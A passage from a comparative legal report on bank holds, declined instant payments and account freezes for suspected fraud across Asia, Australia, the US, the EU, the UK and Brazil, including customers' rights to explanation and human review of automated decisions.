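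Singapore also uses waiting periods. According to the Reserve Bank of India, these last at least 12 hours after risky steps such as activating digital banking on a new device, and banks may suspend or limit outgoing payments during that time.

### When the customer insists on paying

In Singapore, the police can intervene when a scam victim has heard every warning and still wants to pay. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, an officer can order banks to restrict someone's accounts if there is reason to believe that she is about to send money to a scammer and the order is necessary to protect her. British law leaves such cases largely to the contract between bank and customer.

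An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. It can stop transfers and cash withdrawals and cut off the customer's credit. The customer can ask the police for access to money for living expenses, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

This is far more drastic than refusing a payment and, unlike everything else in this comparison, it lets the state override a competent adult's clear wishes about her own money. The government presents it as a last resort for people whom nobody has managed to persuade. A false positive would be a customer whose investment or fiancé was genuine but whom the police did not believe. She would have to appeal to the head of the organisation that made the mistake. The bank would be following an order, so it would have no judgement of its own to defend.

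### Thirty days in the Philippines

The Philippines' 2024 Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act lets banks temporarily hold the money in a "disputed transaction". The dispute can start with a victim's complaint, a request from another bank, or an alert from the bank's own fraud system. The bank needs reasonable grounds to believe the transaction is unusual, has no clear economic purpose, comes from an unknown or illegal source, or results from deception.

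Any one of those grounds is enough, and the first is very wide. Unlike the EU's agreed text, the Philippine Act treats "unusual" as a ground in itself. If a homeowner in Cebu pays a roofer ₱200,000, and the roofer has never received that much at once, an alert from the bank's fraud model could be enough for a hold.

The hold can last up to 30 calendar days, ten times as long as a 72-hour precautionary block, and a court can extend it. The Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, the central bank, set the detailed procedure in circulars in 2025. During the hold, the banks involved verify the transaction together, and the Act lifts bank secrecy between them for that purpose. This lets them follow money through several accounts, much as Brazil's directory does.

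The length makes sense for a chain of mule accounts, where each bank sees only its own part, but it is very hard on a roofer who has already bought the tiles. He should send his bank proof that the money is his, such as a contract or photographs of the finished roof, without waiting to be asked.

The Act protects a bank and its staff from liability for a hold that follows the rules, but a bank with inadequate fraud controls may have to reimburse the victim. Both provisions therefore give the bank a reason to hold a payment like the roofer's.

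### Australia's conditional protection

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025 and is meant to cover banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Among other things, it requires a business that has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam ("actionable scam intelligence") to take reasonable steps to disrupt it. For a bank, that could mean holding a payment.

The Act then protects the bank from civil liability for the disruption if the bank acted in good faith, in line with the framework, and in reasonable proportion to what it knew. The protection ends when the bank works out whether the activity is a scam or after 28 days, whichever comes first. If the activity turns out to be legitimate, the bank must promptly reverse what it did, as far as reasonably practicable.

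The Australian version is better drafted for honest customers than the Philippine one, because the bank's immunity depends on treating them properly. Suppose a bank in Perth freezes a roofer's whole business account over one doubtful A$4,000 payment, when it could have held just that payment. He can argue that the response was disproportionate and that the bank has lost its immunity. He can make the same argument if the bank cleared him on Tuesday but didn't release the money until the following Monday. He would still need a legal claim against the bank, such as breach of contract, because losing immunity does not by itself mean the bank owes him money.

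A bank could hold a payment for two weeks without telling the customer anything and still qualify for the protection, if it met the other conditions. The protection requires suspicion, so it would not cover an Australian bank that delayed every first payment to a new recipient. That bank would have to rely on its contract.

The Act binds a bank only after the government has designated its sector, and enforceable codes are to set out what each sector must do. At the end of November 2025, the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and on what the codes should say. Rules on how and when banks tell customers about a hold would fit naturally in the codes.

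### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Trigger | Time limit | How an honest customer gets free | Protection for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, uniform lag (discussion paper, apparently dropped) | Payment of about ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | Waits, or whitelists the payment or recipient | None proposed |
| India, mule-account hold (proposal) | Link to suspected fraud | Customer has 20 days to reply | Explains the transactions | Depends on the final rules |
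| Singapore, drained accounts (guidelines in force) | Suspected phishing; over half of S$50,000 or more leaves in 24 hours | At least 24 hours, or until she confirms | Confirms the payment or waits | No refund owed under the framework if the bank did its duty |
| Singapore, restriction order (law in force) | Police belief that she will pay a scammer | 30 days, extendable to 180 | Appeals to the Commissioner of Police | The bank is obeying an order |
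| Philippines, disputed funds (law in force) | Reasonable grounds, including that a payment is unusual | 30 days, unless a court extends it | Shows that the transaction is genuine | Immunity if the hold follows the rules |
| Australia, disruption (Act passed; duties depend on designation) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a scam | 28 days of protection | Bank must reverse promptly to keep its immunity | Immunity if in good faith and proportionate |

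India's one-hour lag would have needed no special notice, because every customer would have known about it in advance. Banks would have needed no legal immunity, because customers could always have insisted on paying. As holds get longer and customers have less say over them, banks want more legal protection and customers have a greater need for an explanation.

### Is it better to delay everyone?

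A uniform delay doesn't depend on suspicion, so the bank has none to justify and nobody gets a fraud marker that follows them from bank to bank. It also avoids problems with the tipping-off rule, because a waiting payment doesn't reveal whether the bank suspects anything. People can plan around a delay of an hour if they know about it in advance. And if a fraud model has learned to rate a particular trade or neighbourhood as high-risk, the people in it wait no longer than anyone else.

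The drawback of the lag is that almost everyone who waits is honest. In the invented example of a million payments, the model at the middle threshold wrongly stopped about 1,000. If a fifth of the million payments were large enough for the lag, about 200,000 honest customers would each wait an hour. The 1,000 wrongly stopped payments would add up to as much waiting if each were held for 200 hours, or more than eight days. Brazil's delay is only half an hour, and a British hold usually ends before eight days too. Holds of 30 days would add up to 720,000 hours if every one ran its full length.

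Hours are a poor measure of harm, of course. A thousand people who each lose access to their money for a week suffer more than a crowd who each wait until after lunch. But the comparison shows that a uniform delay has to be nearly painless to be worthwhile. It pays for itself only if

p × q × L > c

where p is the share of delayed payments that are fraudulent, q the share of victims who change their minds in time, L the average loss, and c the average cost of the wait to each customer. Take the earlier fraud rate of 0.01%, the Indian average loss of ₹179,000, and suppose that one victim in five cancels. The benefit is then about ₹3.60 per delayed payment. For payments that a model has flagged, of which 6.5% are fraudulent, it is about ₹2,300. A bank can justify a good deal of trouble for a flagged customer and very little for an unflagged one.

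The Reserve Bank of India offers no evidence on how many victims realize within an hour that they are being scammed, so q is the weakest number here. The Reserve Bank does expect criminals to persuade some victims to use the whitelist. This is a serious problem, because the whitelist makes the delay tolerable for honest customers but also lets a victim skip it while a criminal is on the phone. Removing the whitelist would protect victims better, but it would make customers with real emergencies wait.

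Instant payments are useful between strangers largely because the recipient can rely on them at once, and the right to cancel weakens that assurance. Suppose the homeowner sells her old motorbike to a stranger, who orders the payment in front of her and shows her the debit on his phone. If she hands over the keys, he can ride away and cancel. She would have to wait an hour with him or insist that he whitelist the payment, and careful sellers would soon insist on whitelisting every time.

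An hour's delay on every payment above ₹10,000 therefore looks hard to justify. The case is stronger at ₹50,000, because the delay would still cover nearly all the money lost to fraud but affect fewer everyday payments. It would be stronger still if the delay applied only to first payments to a new recipient, so that regular payments such as rent went through immediately. Sweden's banks took a roughly similar approach in 2024, when they added extra confirmation steps for new recipients and left each bank to design its own. The Reserve Bank also asked whether the delay should be optional, depending on how risky the payer's bank considered the payment. That would spare most customers the wait, but banks would again be relying on a fraud model to decide whose payments to delay.

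## What protects a US customer whose instant payment is declined?

The United States has no uniform delay like the one India considered, and no general federal rule on when a bank may stop a payment it suspects is fraudulent. Many states let banks delay transactions when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer. A consumer's best protection against a declined payment is a 1978 statute that makes a bank liable for failing to carry out a transfer the consumer properly ordered, but the bank's account terms may take away that protection.

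### Two systems and several layers of law

The Federal Reserve Banks run FedNow, which opened in 2023 and had 1,600 participants by early 2026, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services. The Clearing House, which large banks own, has run the other system, RTP, since 2017. Customers may not know which one their bank used.

| Layer | Whom it covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it | Consumers and their banks | Refunds for unauthorised transfers; damages for transfers the bank fails to make |
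| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted | Mainly business payments | Rules on accepting and rejecting orders; narrow damages |
| Regulation J, issued by the Federal Reserve Board | Every FedNow payment | Immediate credit to the recipient, with an exception for suspicious payments |
| FedNow's circular and procedures; RTP's private rules | Mainly the participating banks | Response times, status messages and returns |

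Article 4A normally does not apply to a transfer if the Act governs any part of it. However, Regulation J, as set out in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), applies Article 4A to consumers' FedNow payments too, but the Act prevails if the two conflict.

### When the sending bank declines

Regulation J covers orders that banks send through FedNow, so it doesn't apply when a bank's fraud model stops a customer's order before the bank sends it. Under Article 4A, a bank has no duty to accept a customer's order unless it has expressly agreed to do so. It can reject the order by notifying the customer, and the notice doesn't need any particular wording.

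Neither the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nor Regulation E requires a bank to tell a consumer that it has declined a one-off transfer or to explain why. But the US tipping-off rule does not stop the bank from saying that the payment failed. In their 2026 procedures, the Federal Reserve Banks call it "best practice" to tell the payer whether a FedNow payment succeeded, but they do not require it.

RTP has a firmer rule. Banks must immediately make a payment's status available to their customers, according to the *Real Time Payments (RTP) Self-Audit Reference Guide* (2025), which the technology supplier CU*Answers wrote for credit unions. The rules do not define "immediately", and each bank may set its own standard. The duty may not cover an order that the bank's model stopped before it became an RTP payment.

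### When the receiving bank hesitates

FedNow rejects a payment if the receiving bank does not answer in time, so a slow fraud check can stop a payment that nobody suspects of fraud.

A bank may respond to a FedNow payment with "accept without posting" only if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient is not entitled or permitted to receive the money. The proposed version of Regulation J gave possible sanctions violations as its example. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that eleven commenters, including a consumer group, wanted the exception explicitly widened. The Board kept the wording but added suspected fraud as an example in its official commentary. According to Vixio, a regulatory news service, some commenters had asked for the looser test of "reasonable suspicion" and others for full discretion. The Board rejected full discretion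 because it considered limits on delay critical to the speed of instant payments.

A receiving bank needs no such cause to reject a payment outright. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), the contract terms for FedNow, applies the test only when a bank accepts a payment without posting it. The bank therefore needs better grounds to hold a payment and investigate than to turn it away. Rejection may suit the payer, who keeps her money and can try another route, but it gives the bank little reason to find out whether its suspicion was correct. RTP is stricter here too, since receiving banks must accept every payment unless the rules make an exception.

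Under the 2022 circular, the receiving bank also had to accept or reject a held payment by midnight Eastern Time on the next business day, unless it believed that accepting or rejecting it might be unlawful. The procedures are less strict because they allow the bank to report that its investigation is still pending, but the circular prevails if the two conflict. The Reserve Banks rewrote the circular effective 5 January 2026, but Federal Reserve Financial Services (2025) did not include this deadline among the changes it highlighted.

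Recipients cannot enforce the duty to credit them immediately. In the Board's example, a bank accepts a payment at 10 a.m. and releases the money at 5 p.m. The bank has broken Regulation J, but the recipient has no claim under that provision.

### Is the bank liable for a payment it did not make?

Section 910 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Liability of financial institutions*, makes a bank liable to a consumer for "all damages proximately caused" by its failure to make a properly instructed transfer correctly and on time. "Proximately" means that the loss must follow closely enough from the failure for the bank to be legally responsible. The consumer does not have to prove that the bank was careless.

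The bank is not liable if the account holds too little money, a court order or similar claim restricts the funds, the transfer would exceed a credit limit, or a cash machine has run out of cash. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can add exceptions by regulation, but Regulation E has no general exception for suspected fraud. A bank can also avoid liability by proving that the customer already knew about a technical fault, or that something beyond the bank's control caused the failure despite reasonable care. It would struggle to use the second defense for a payment blocked by its own fraud model.

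The bank's best defence is that the same sentence of the Act requires it to make transfers "in accordance with the terms and conditions of an account". If the account agreement lets the bank decline payments it finds suspicious, the bank can argue that it did what it promised. Regulation E gives this reading some support, because its model disclosure to customers states that the agreement may contain other exceptions.

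The customer can reply that Congress listed the exceptions and gave a regulator, not the banks, the power to add to them. The list would matter much less if every bank could add its own exceptions in its customer agreement. Section 914 of the Act also bars agreements that waive consumers' rights under the Act.

The bank's reading fits the wording better, but it does not excuse every decline. If the agreement lets the bank decline payments it "reasonably believes" to be fraudulent, an alert alone is weak support for that belief when most alerts are false. A clause that gives the bank "sole discretion" is harder to challenge, because the customer would have to argue that the clause is a forbidden waiver or that the bank used its discretion in bad faith. If the agreement has no clause on suspected fraud, her claim is strong.

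If the bank's failure to make the payment was unintentional and came from a genuine error, despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors, the bank is still liable, but only for "actual damages proved". Whether a false positive qualifies is debatable, because the decline was intentional and only the suspicion of fraud was mistaken. The bank would need procedures for avoiding wrongful declines as well as for catching fraud. The testing that US guidance on model risk recommends might provide some evidence of those procedures.

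### Unauthorised transfers have much clearer rules

| | A thief pays from her account | Her bank declines her genuine payment |
|---|---|---|
| Her loss | Capped at $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss; more if she delays | No fixed sum; she must prove what the decline cost her |
| The bank's deadline | 10 business days to investigate, or usually 45 if it provisionally credits her account | None |
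| Burden of proof | The bank must show that she authorised the transfer or that the conditions for her liability exist | She must show a proper instruction and a resulting loss |
| Explanation | Written findings if the bank decides there was no error | None required |

A customer can try to use the same error procedure after a decline, since Regulation E counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error. But the bank can answer that no transfer took place. The procedure is more likely to help if the bank debited her account but never sent the money.

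If a thief sends money from a consumer's account through FedNow, the bank must give the consumer any refund the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires, even if the bank has no right to recover the payment through FedNow. The Act generally does not require a refund for authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which the customer is tricked into sending the payment. A US bank therefore has the strongest legal incentive to decline too many payments when it suspects that someone else is using the customer's account.

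### Federal policy since 2025

In June 2025 three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) published a request for information on payments fraud. They asked for comments by 18 September on cooperation, public education, regulation and supervision, data sharing, and the Reserve Banks' services. The request did not change any bank's obligations.

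The Reserve Banks have since changed some of their services, although their announcement did not present the changes as a response to the request. Since January 2026, FedNow's terms have expressly let the Reserve Banks share banks' fraud contacts with other financial institutions, which could help two banks resolve a doubtful payment faster. The Reserve Banks also planned to introduce payee name verification during 2026, and FedNow's April 2026 procedures list a fraud tool called "network intelligence". These changes may prevent some mistaken declines, but they don't entitle a customer to have a decline reconsidered.

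The Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed letting FedNow participants send payments through intermediary banks, mainly so that FedNow could carry the domestic part of an international transfer. Comments closed on 9 June. The proposal does not deal with declines, but an intermediary would probably run its own fraud checks, so a payment could be stopped at one more point.

Federal policy on unfair account closures offers little help when a bank's fraud system blocks a legitimate payment by mistake. President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directed regulators to act against banks that restrict services because of customers' political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful businesses that the banks disfavour for political reasons. A firearms dealer might have grounds for a complaint if he could show that his bank kept blocking his payments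 for political reasons, but a tenant whose rent payment was blocked because it resembled a scam would not. The order also gives customers no new right to sue.

### A declined rent payment

A tenant in Columbus, Ohio, owes $1,800 in rent by Friday, and her landlord has just changed banks. On Friday evening she enters the new account number correctly and orders an instant payment from an account that holds $3,000. Her bank's fraud model declines the payment because it is large and the receiving account is unfamiliar. The app shows only a message to try again later. On Monday she sends the rent by a transfer that costs $25, and the landlord charges her a $90 late fee.

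The customer can claim $115 from her bank under section 910. She gave a proper instruction, her account had enough money, and none of the listed exceptions applies, so the result depends on the account agreement. The bank may also argue that she could have avoided the fee by phoning on Friday evening, but that argument is weak if nobody was there to answer. She should keep a screenshot of the decline and the landlord's demand for the fee. She has one year to sue.

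If her bank sends the payment and the landlord's bank rejects it, she will probably bear the $115 herself. Her bank can say that the rejection was beyond its control. Section 910 is hard to apply to the landlord's bank because she has no account there and gave it no instruction.

She is worse off if the landlord's bank accepts the payment without posting it. The $1,800 has left her account, but the landlord cannot use it. Under the circular's 2022 wording, his bank normally has until midnight on Monday to decide. Under Article 4A, a debt is paid when the recipient's bank accepts the order, but Regulation J treats this order as not yet accepted. So unless the lease provides otherwise, she is still late with the rent, and the $1,200 left in her account is not enough to pay it again. She can ask her bank to send a status request, which the landlord's bank must answer.

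| Claim | Prospects |
|---|---|
| Tenant against her own bank for declining, under section 910 | Strong without a fraud clause; uncertain if the clause requires a reasonable belief; weak if it gives the bank sole discretion |
| Tenant against her own bank, for breach of contract | Depends on the same clause and on any limit on damages |
| Tenant's error claim under Regulation E | Doubtful if no money left her account |
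| Tenant against the landlord's bank, under section 910 | Doubtful, because she gave that bank no instruction |
| Landlord against his bank, for breaking Regulation J's duty of immediate credit | None |
| Landlord against his bank, for withholding an accepted payment, under Article 4A | Possible, but not while the bank is properly holding the payment without having accepted it |

If the tenant were a bakery paying from a business account, section 910 would not apply. Under Article 4A, the bank would owe the bakery its expenses and lost interest only if it had expressly agreed to carry out the order. Three days' interest on $1,800 at 4% a year is 59 cents. The $90 late fee would probably count as a consequential loss, which the bank would owe only if it had agreed in writing to cover such losses.

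## Can the customer demand an explanation and a human review?

Customers in the EU, the UK and Brazil can often demand a review, an explanation or both under data-protection law, which applies alongside the payment rules. Their rights are strongest when software has frozen a whole account and weakest when it has refused one small transfer. But if the bank froze the account because it suspects the customer of a crime, the law may forbid the bank from explaining much.

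The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the roofer in Lyon can rely on it if he trades in his own name, but a roofing company cannot.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has interpreted this right in two cases about credit scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the court explained that the right applies only when there is a decision, software alone made it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

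The first condition is easy to meet. The Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, so refusing a payment, holding it or freezing an account should all count.

The second depends on what the bank's staff actually do. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), guidelines by Europe's data-protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". When a bank refuses an instant payment within ten seconds, software has almost certainly decided alone, but an analyst may have approved a freeze. In the earlier invented example, the middle threshold produced about 1,070 alerts per million payments. An analyst who had to clear them all in an eight-hour day would have about 27 seconds for each, hardly enough to do more than confirm the score.

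The third condition causes most of the disputes. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when a company cancels a contract. For significant effects, the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, but they don't mention refused payments. The Lisbon homeowner could argue that a refusal has a legal effect because her bank owes her a duty to carry out valid orders. The bank could answer that she still has her money and her contract, and can order the payment again. Neither CJEU ruling decides this question.

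### When a bank may let software decide alone

Article 22 is a prohibition, so a bank can breach it even if no customer objects. It has three exceptions.

A bank may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. This exception suits instant payments because no employee could check one in ten seconds. It suits a two-week freeze much less well, since an employee could review that on the first day. It also fits badly when the homeowner's bank refuses her payment because its model rates the roofer as a likely fraudster. The decision may affect him as much as her, but he has no contract with that bank.

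EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it sets out suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention as a possible purpose of such a law. However, PSD2 is vague about suspicious payments, so it is a weak basis for automated refusals.

The last exception is explicit consent. It is a poor fit for fraud checks, because people must be free to refuse consent, and a bank would be unlikely to open an account for someone who refused the checks.

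A customer whom Article 22 protects can insist that a person look at her case, whichever exception the bank uses. A bank that relies on contract or consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same three rights, and must also require sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

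Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade-union membership. Payment histories often reveal such information through clinic bills, donations to a mosque and union dues. A bank may base an automated decision on this data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It would therefore need much more justification for a model that treats donations to a religious charity as a warning sign than for one that uses the age of the recipient's account.

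### Three blocked customers

Suppose the homeowner's bank refuses a €40 transfer to a friend for dinner, but the payment goes through that evening. Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply, because the effect on her is trivial. She can still use her general right of access to ask for the personal data the bank holds about her, which arguably includes her fraud score.

Suppose a bank refuses to send a customer's €40,000 house deposit on the afternoon it is due, and the seller accepts another offer. The effect on her is serious, and she has the better argument on the wording of Article 22, which refers to a decision that affects "him or her", not to the usual effect of such decisions. The bank could argue that most refused payments do little harm, that it had no way of knowing about her deadline, and that it needs to know in advance whether its system is lawful. But winning the argument later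 won't get her the house, because she needs to reach someone at the bank that afternoon and the GDPR normally gives the bank a month to answer a request.

A customer has the strongest case for demanding an explanation and a human review when software freezes a whole account without any meaningful human involvement. A freeze that leaves someone unable to pay rent or buy food has a significant effect on them, under any sensible reading of that term.

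The closest enforcement case involved Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The software deactivated accounts without any human review during that period, and Uber has appealed against the fine, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine was based on Article 22 and the duty to inform people when collecting their data, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

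Unlike Uber, banks can argue in their defence that the law requires them to monitor payments for fraud. This duty helps justify an automatic stop in the first few seconds, but it does little to justify leaving an account frozen for days before anyone looks at it.

### When another company calculates the score

In *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

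The CJEU disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

If a bank buys fraud scores from an outside supplier and refuses nearly every payment above a certain score, the supplier may itself be making a decision under Article 22 and may owe the customer its own explanation.

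It is less clear how heavily a bank must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, stresses that the ruling depends on this finding. The ruling may therefore not cover a bank that combines an outside score with twenty signals of its own. The result may also differ if the supplier only runs software on the bank's instructions, because the bank would then normally be responsible for the decision. And the case concerned loans, so the Court did not have to consider whether refusing a single payment is serious enough.

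### What counts as an explanation

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

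In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. A company can't satisfy this by providing a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because few people could understand either. It must explain concisely which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

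A bank therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just because its model is complicated. If Article 22 applies to the homeowner's payment, a useful explanation might be that she had never paid this account, the amount was ten times her usual transfer, and the recipient's account was six days old.

The last of those facts is about the roofer, and the bank may also regard its method as a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that wants to withhold information to protect another person's data or a trade secret must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

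The ruling does not cover how to treat information that a bank withholds to keep criminals from learning its methods. Banks may call their thresholds trade secrets, but they withhold them mainly to prevent crime rather than to protect themselves from competitors. The GDPR lets legislators restrict the right to an explanation where this is necessary and proportionate. A bank therefore can't rely on its own security policy to keep its methods secret, and will need to point to such a law or let an authority weigh its interests against the customer's.

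Nobody asked the Court whether the effect on CK was significant, so the case doesn't show that Article 22 covers small payments, even though her contract was worth only €10 a month. This route can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment.

### Safeguards in the new payment rules

The Payment Services Regulation has been agreed but is not yet law. In the Council of the EU's April text, recital 86f allows a refusal or suspension based solely on automated processing only if the bank has applied suitable measures to protect the customer's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

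Read literally, this goes further than Article 22. It covers every automated refusal, including that of the €40 payment for dinner, with no need to show a significant effect. It also protects every "payment service user", which in payment law includes companies and recipients.

But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and does not create duties by itself, and this one doesn't list the measures. *SCHUFA* suggests that they must include human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision. A critic could object that a law authorising automated decisions must lay down the safeguards itself, and that a general reference in a recital is too vague. If a court agreed, banks would have to rely on the contract exception instead.

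In May 2025 some member states complained that the draft rules on refusals and freezes did not fit well with the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Summary Note on fraud prevention* (2025). The redraft tried to limit automation to the first step, the suspension, and required a further assessment before the final decision.

A person can review an ordinary transfer before the bank makes its final decision, but the ten-second limit on instant payments leaves no time for that. Software can therefore make the final decision on an instant payment, and any human review has to come afterwards.

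The 2025 draft would also have required a receiving bank that delayed the roofer's money to tell him, unless another law forbade it, so that he could give his side and contest the delay. The April 2026 text does not include this duty.

### Will Article 22 change?

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a change to Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first compromise draft left the change out.

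The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a second draft, from April 2026, which kept the prohibition but clarified the contract exception. Under this draft, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken the best argument against automated freezes, that an employee has plenty of time to review them. The customer would keep her right to human intervention after the decision.

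On 21 October, member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step is talks with Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 applies in its present form until those talks produce a law.

### The UK and Brazil

Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, but stricter rules remain for sensitive data. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

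The Leeds homeowner can still ask for a person to review a significant decision, although her bank's fraud model no longer has to fall under one of three exceptions. A British bank can hold a payment for up to four business days, which gives it time to involve a person before refusing it. British courts may take account of the two CJEU rulings but need not follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU.

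Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of automated decisions that affect their interests. The effect doesn't have to be significant, so the Olinda roofer could probably use the article to challenge a 72-hour block that software imposed. The original 2018 text required a person to carry out the review, but a 2019 amendment removed that requirement. A bank could now argue that review by a second program is enough.

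| | EU | UK | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, and stricter rules for sensitive data | Permission, with a right to request a review |
| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant | Any effect on the person's interests |
| Review by a person | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Explanation | The procedure and principles actually applied | Information about the decision | The criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets |

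If a Brazilian company withholds information as a trade secret, the data-protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could reveal that the model treats a whole neighbourhood as suspicious, but the roofer won't learn from it why the bank blocked his R$4,000.

### What the tipping-off rule forbids

The tipping-off rule, which banks often give as a reason for saying nothing, does not cover the fact that a bank refused a payment, or the risk of fraud to the payer. The April text of the Payment Services Regulation refers to the version of the rule in the EU's 2024 money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. Under that version, a bank must not reveal that it is assessing or has assessed a transaction for a suspicion report, that it has sent or will send information to the authorities, or that it is carrying out or may carry out such an analysis.

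Under Recital 86b, fraud is a crime that triggers the reporting duties, even when the payer is the likely victim. Many fraud refusals will therefore come with a suspicion report, and banks will have to word their explanations carefully to avoid hinting at it. Yet for ordinary transfers, under the same text, banks are expected to tell payers enough to understand the risk. The legislators evidently thought a bank could explain the danger without mentioning the report.

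A bank can explain a block much more easily to the homeowner than to the roofer. The bank wants to protect her, and a good explanation may stop her from paying a criminal by another route. If the roofer's own bank suspects him of running a mule account, giving him almost any specific reason could warn him. He may therefore get the least information, even though he has the strongest claim under Article 22.

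The tipping-off rule restricts what the bank may tell him, but an employee can still review the freeze and read the invoices he sends. A bank that refuses to review his case because it "cannot discuss" it is confusing its duty not to tip him off with its duty to review the case.

### Would an explanation teach criminals to avoid detection?

An explanation could help criminals evade the fraud system, depending on how detailed it is. Criminals already learn something from every refusal. If a bank refused all payments to new recipients above a fixed amount somewhere below €6,400, a criminal could find that amount to within €100 in six trial payments by halving the range each time. The search would be harder in practice, because real models combine many signals and repeated trials look suspicious. If the bank's message stated the limit, the criminal would not need to search for it.

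Banks should therefore be most careful about revealing signals that a criminal can easily change. If a bank reveals that it noticed a phone call in progress, criminals will tell the next victim to hang up before paying. It is safer to tell the homeowner that the recipient's account is new, because a criminal who wants an older account has to wait or buy one. Banks gain little by hiding that a large first payment attracts attention, since fraudsters already know this.

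The table applies these distinctions to messages a bank in the EU might send.

| Message | To a payer who may be a victim | To an account holder under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| "We have refused this payment" or "We have restricted your account" | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| "Software made this decision, and you can ask a person to review it" | Yes | Yes, if it is true and reveals no report |
| "Please send us the invoice or contract" | Yes | Usually, if the request doesn't reveal an analysis for a suspicion report |
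| "You have not paid this account before, and the amount is unusually large" | Yes, though these facts alone do not justify a refusal under the agreed EU text | Does not apply |
| "Other people have reported the account you are paying" | Possibly, after weighing the recipient's data-protection rights | Does not apply |
| "We would have accepted €2,900" | Probably lawful but unwise | Probably lawful but unwise |
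| "We have reported this to the authorities" | No | No |

A bank that can't give its real reason should not make up another. If the roofer's bank blames "routine maintenance" for a freeze that came from a fraud score, he may wait for the maintenance to end instead of asking for a review and sending proof of his work. The message would also fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet*, which requires an explanation of what the company actually did.

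## What do supervisors expect of the fraud model itself?

A human review can correct one wrong decision, but the bank's model may be making the same mistake with thousands of other customers. Supervisors can check for this more easily than customers can, because they can ask for the bank's test results. Most of what they expect of a model is set out in guidance rather than law, and no authority in the countries compared here appears to set a maximum false-positive rate.

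### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must meet standards for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Point 5(b) of Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

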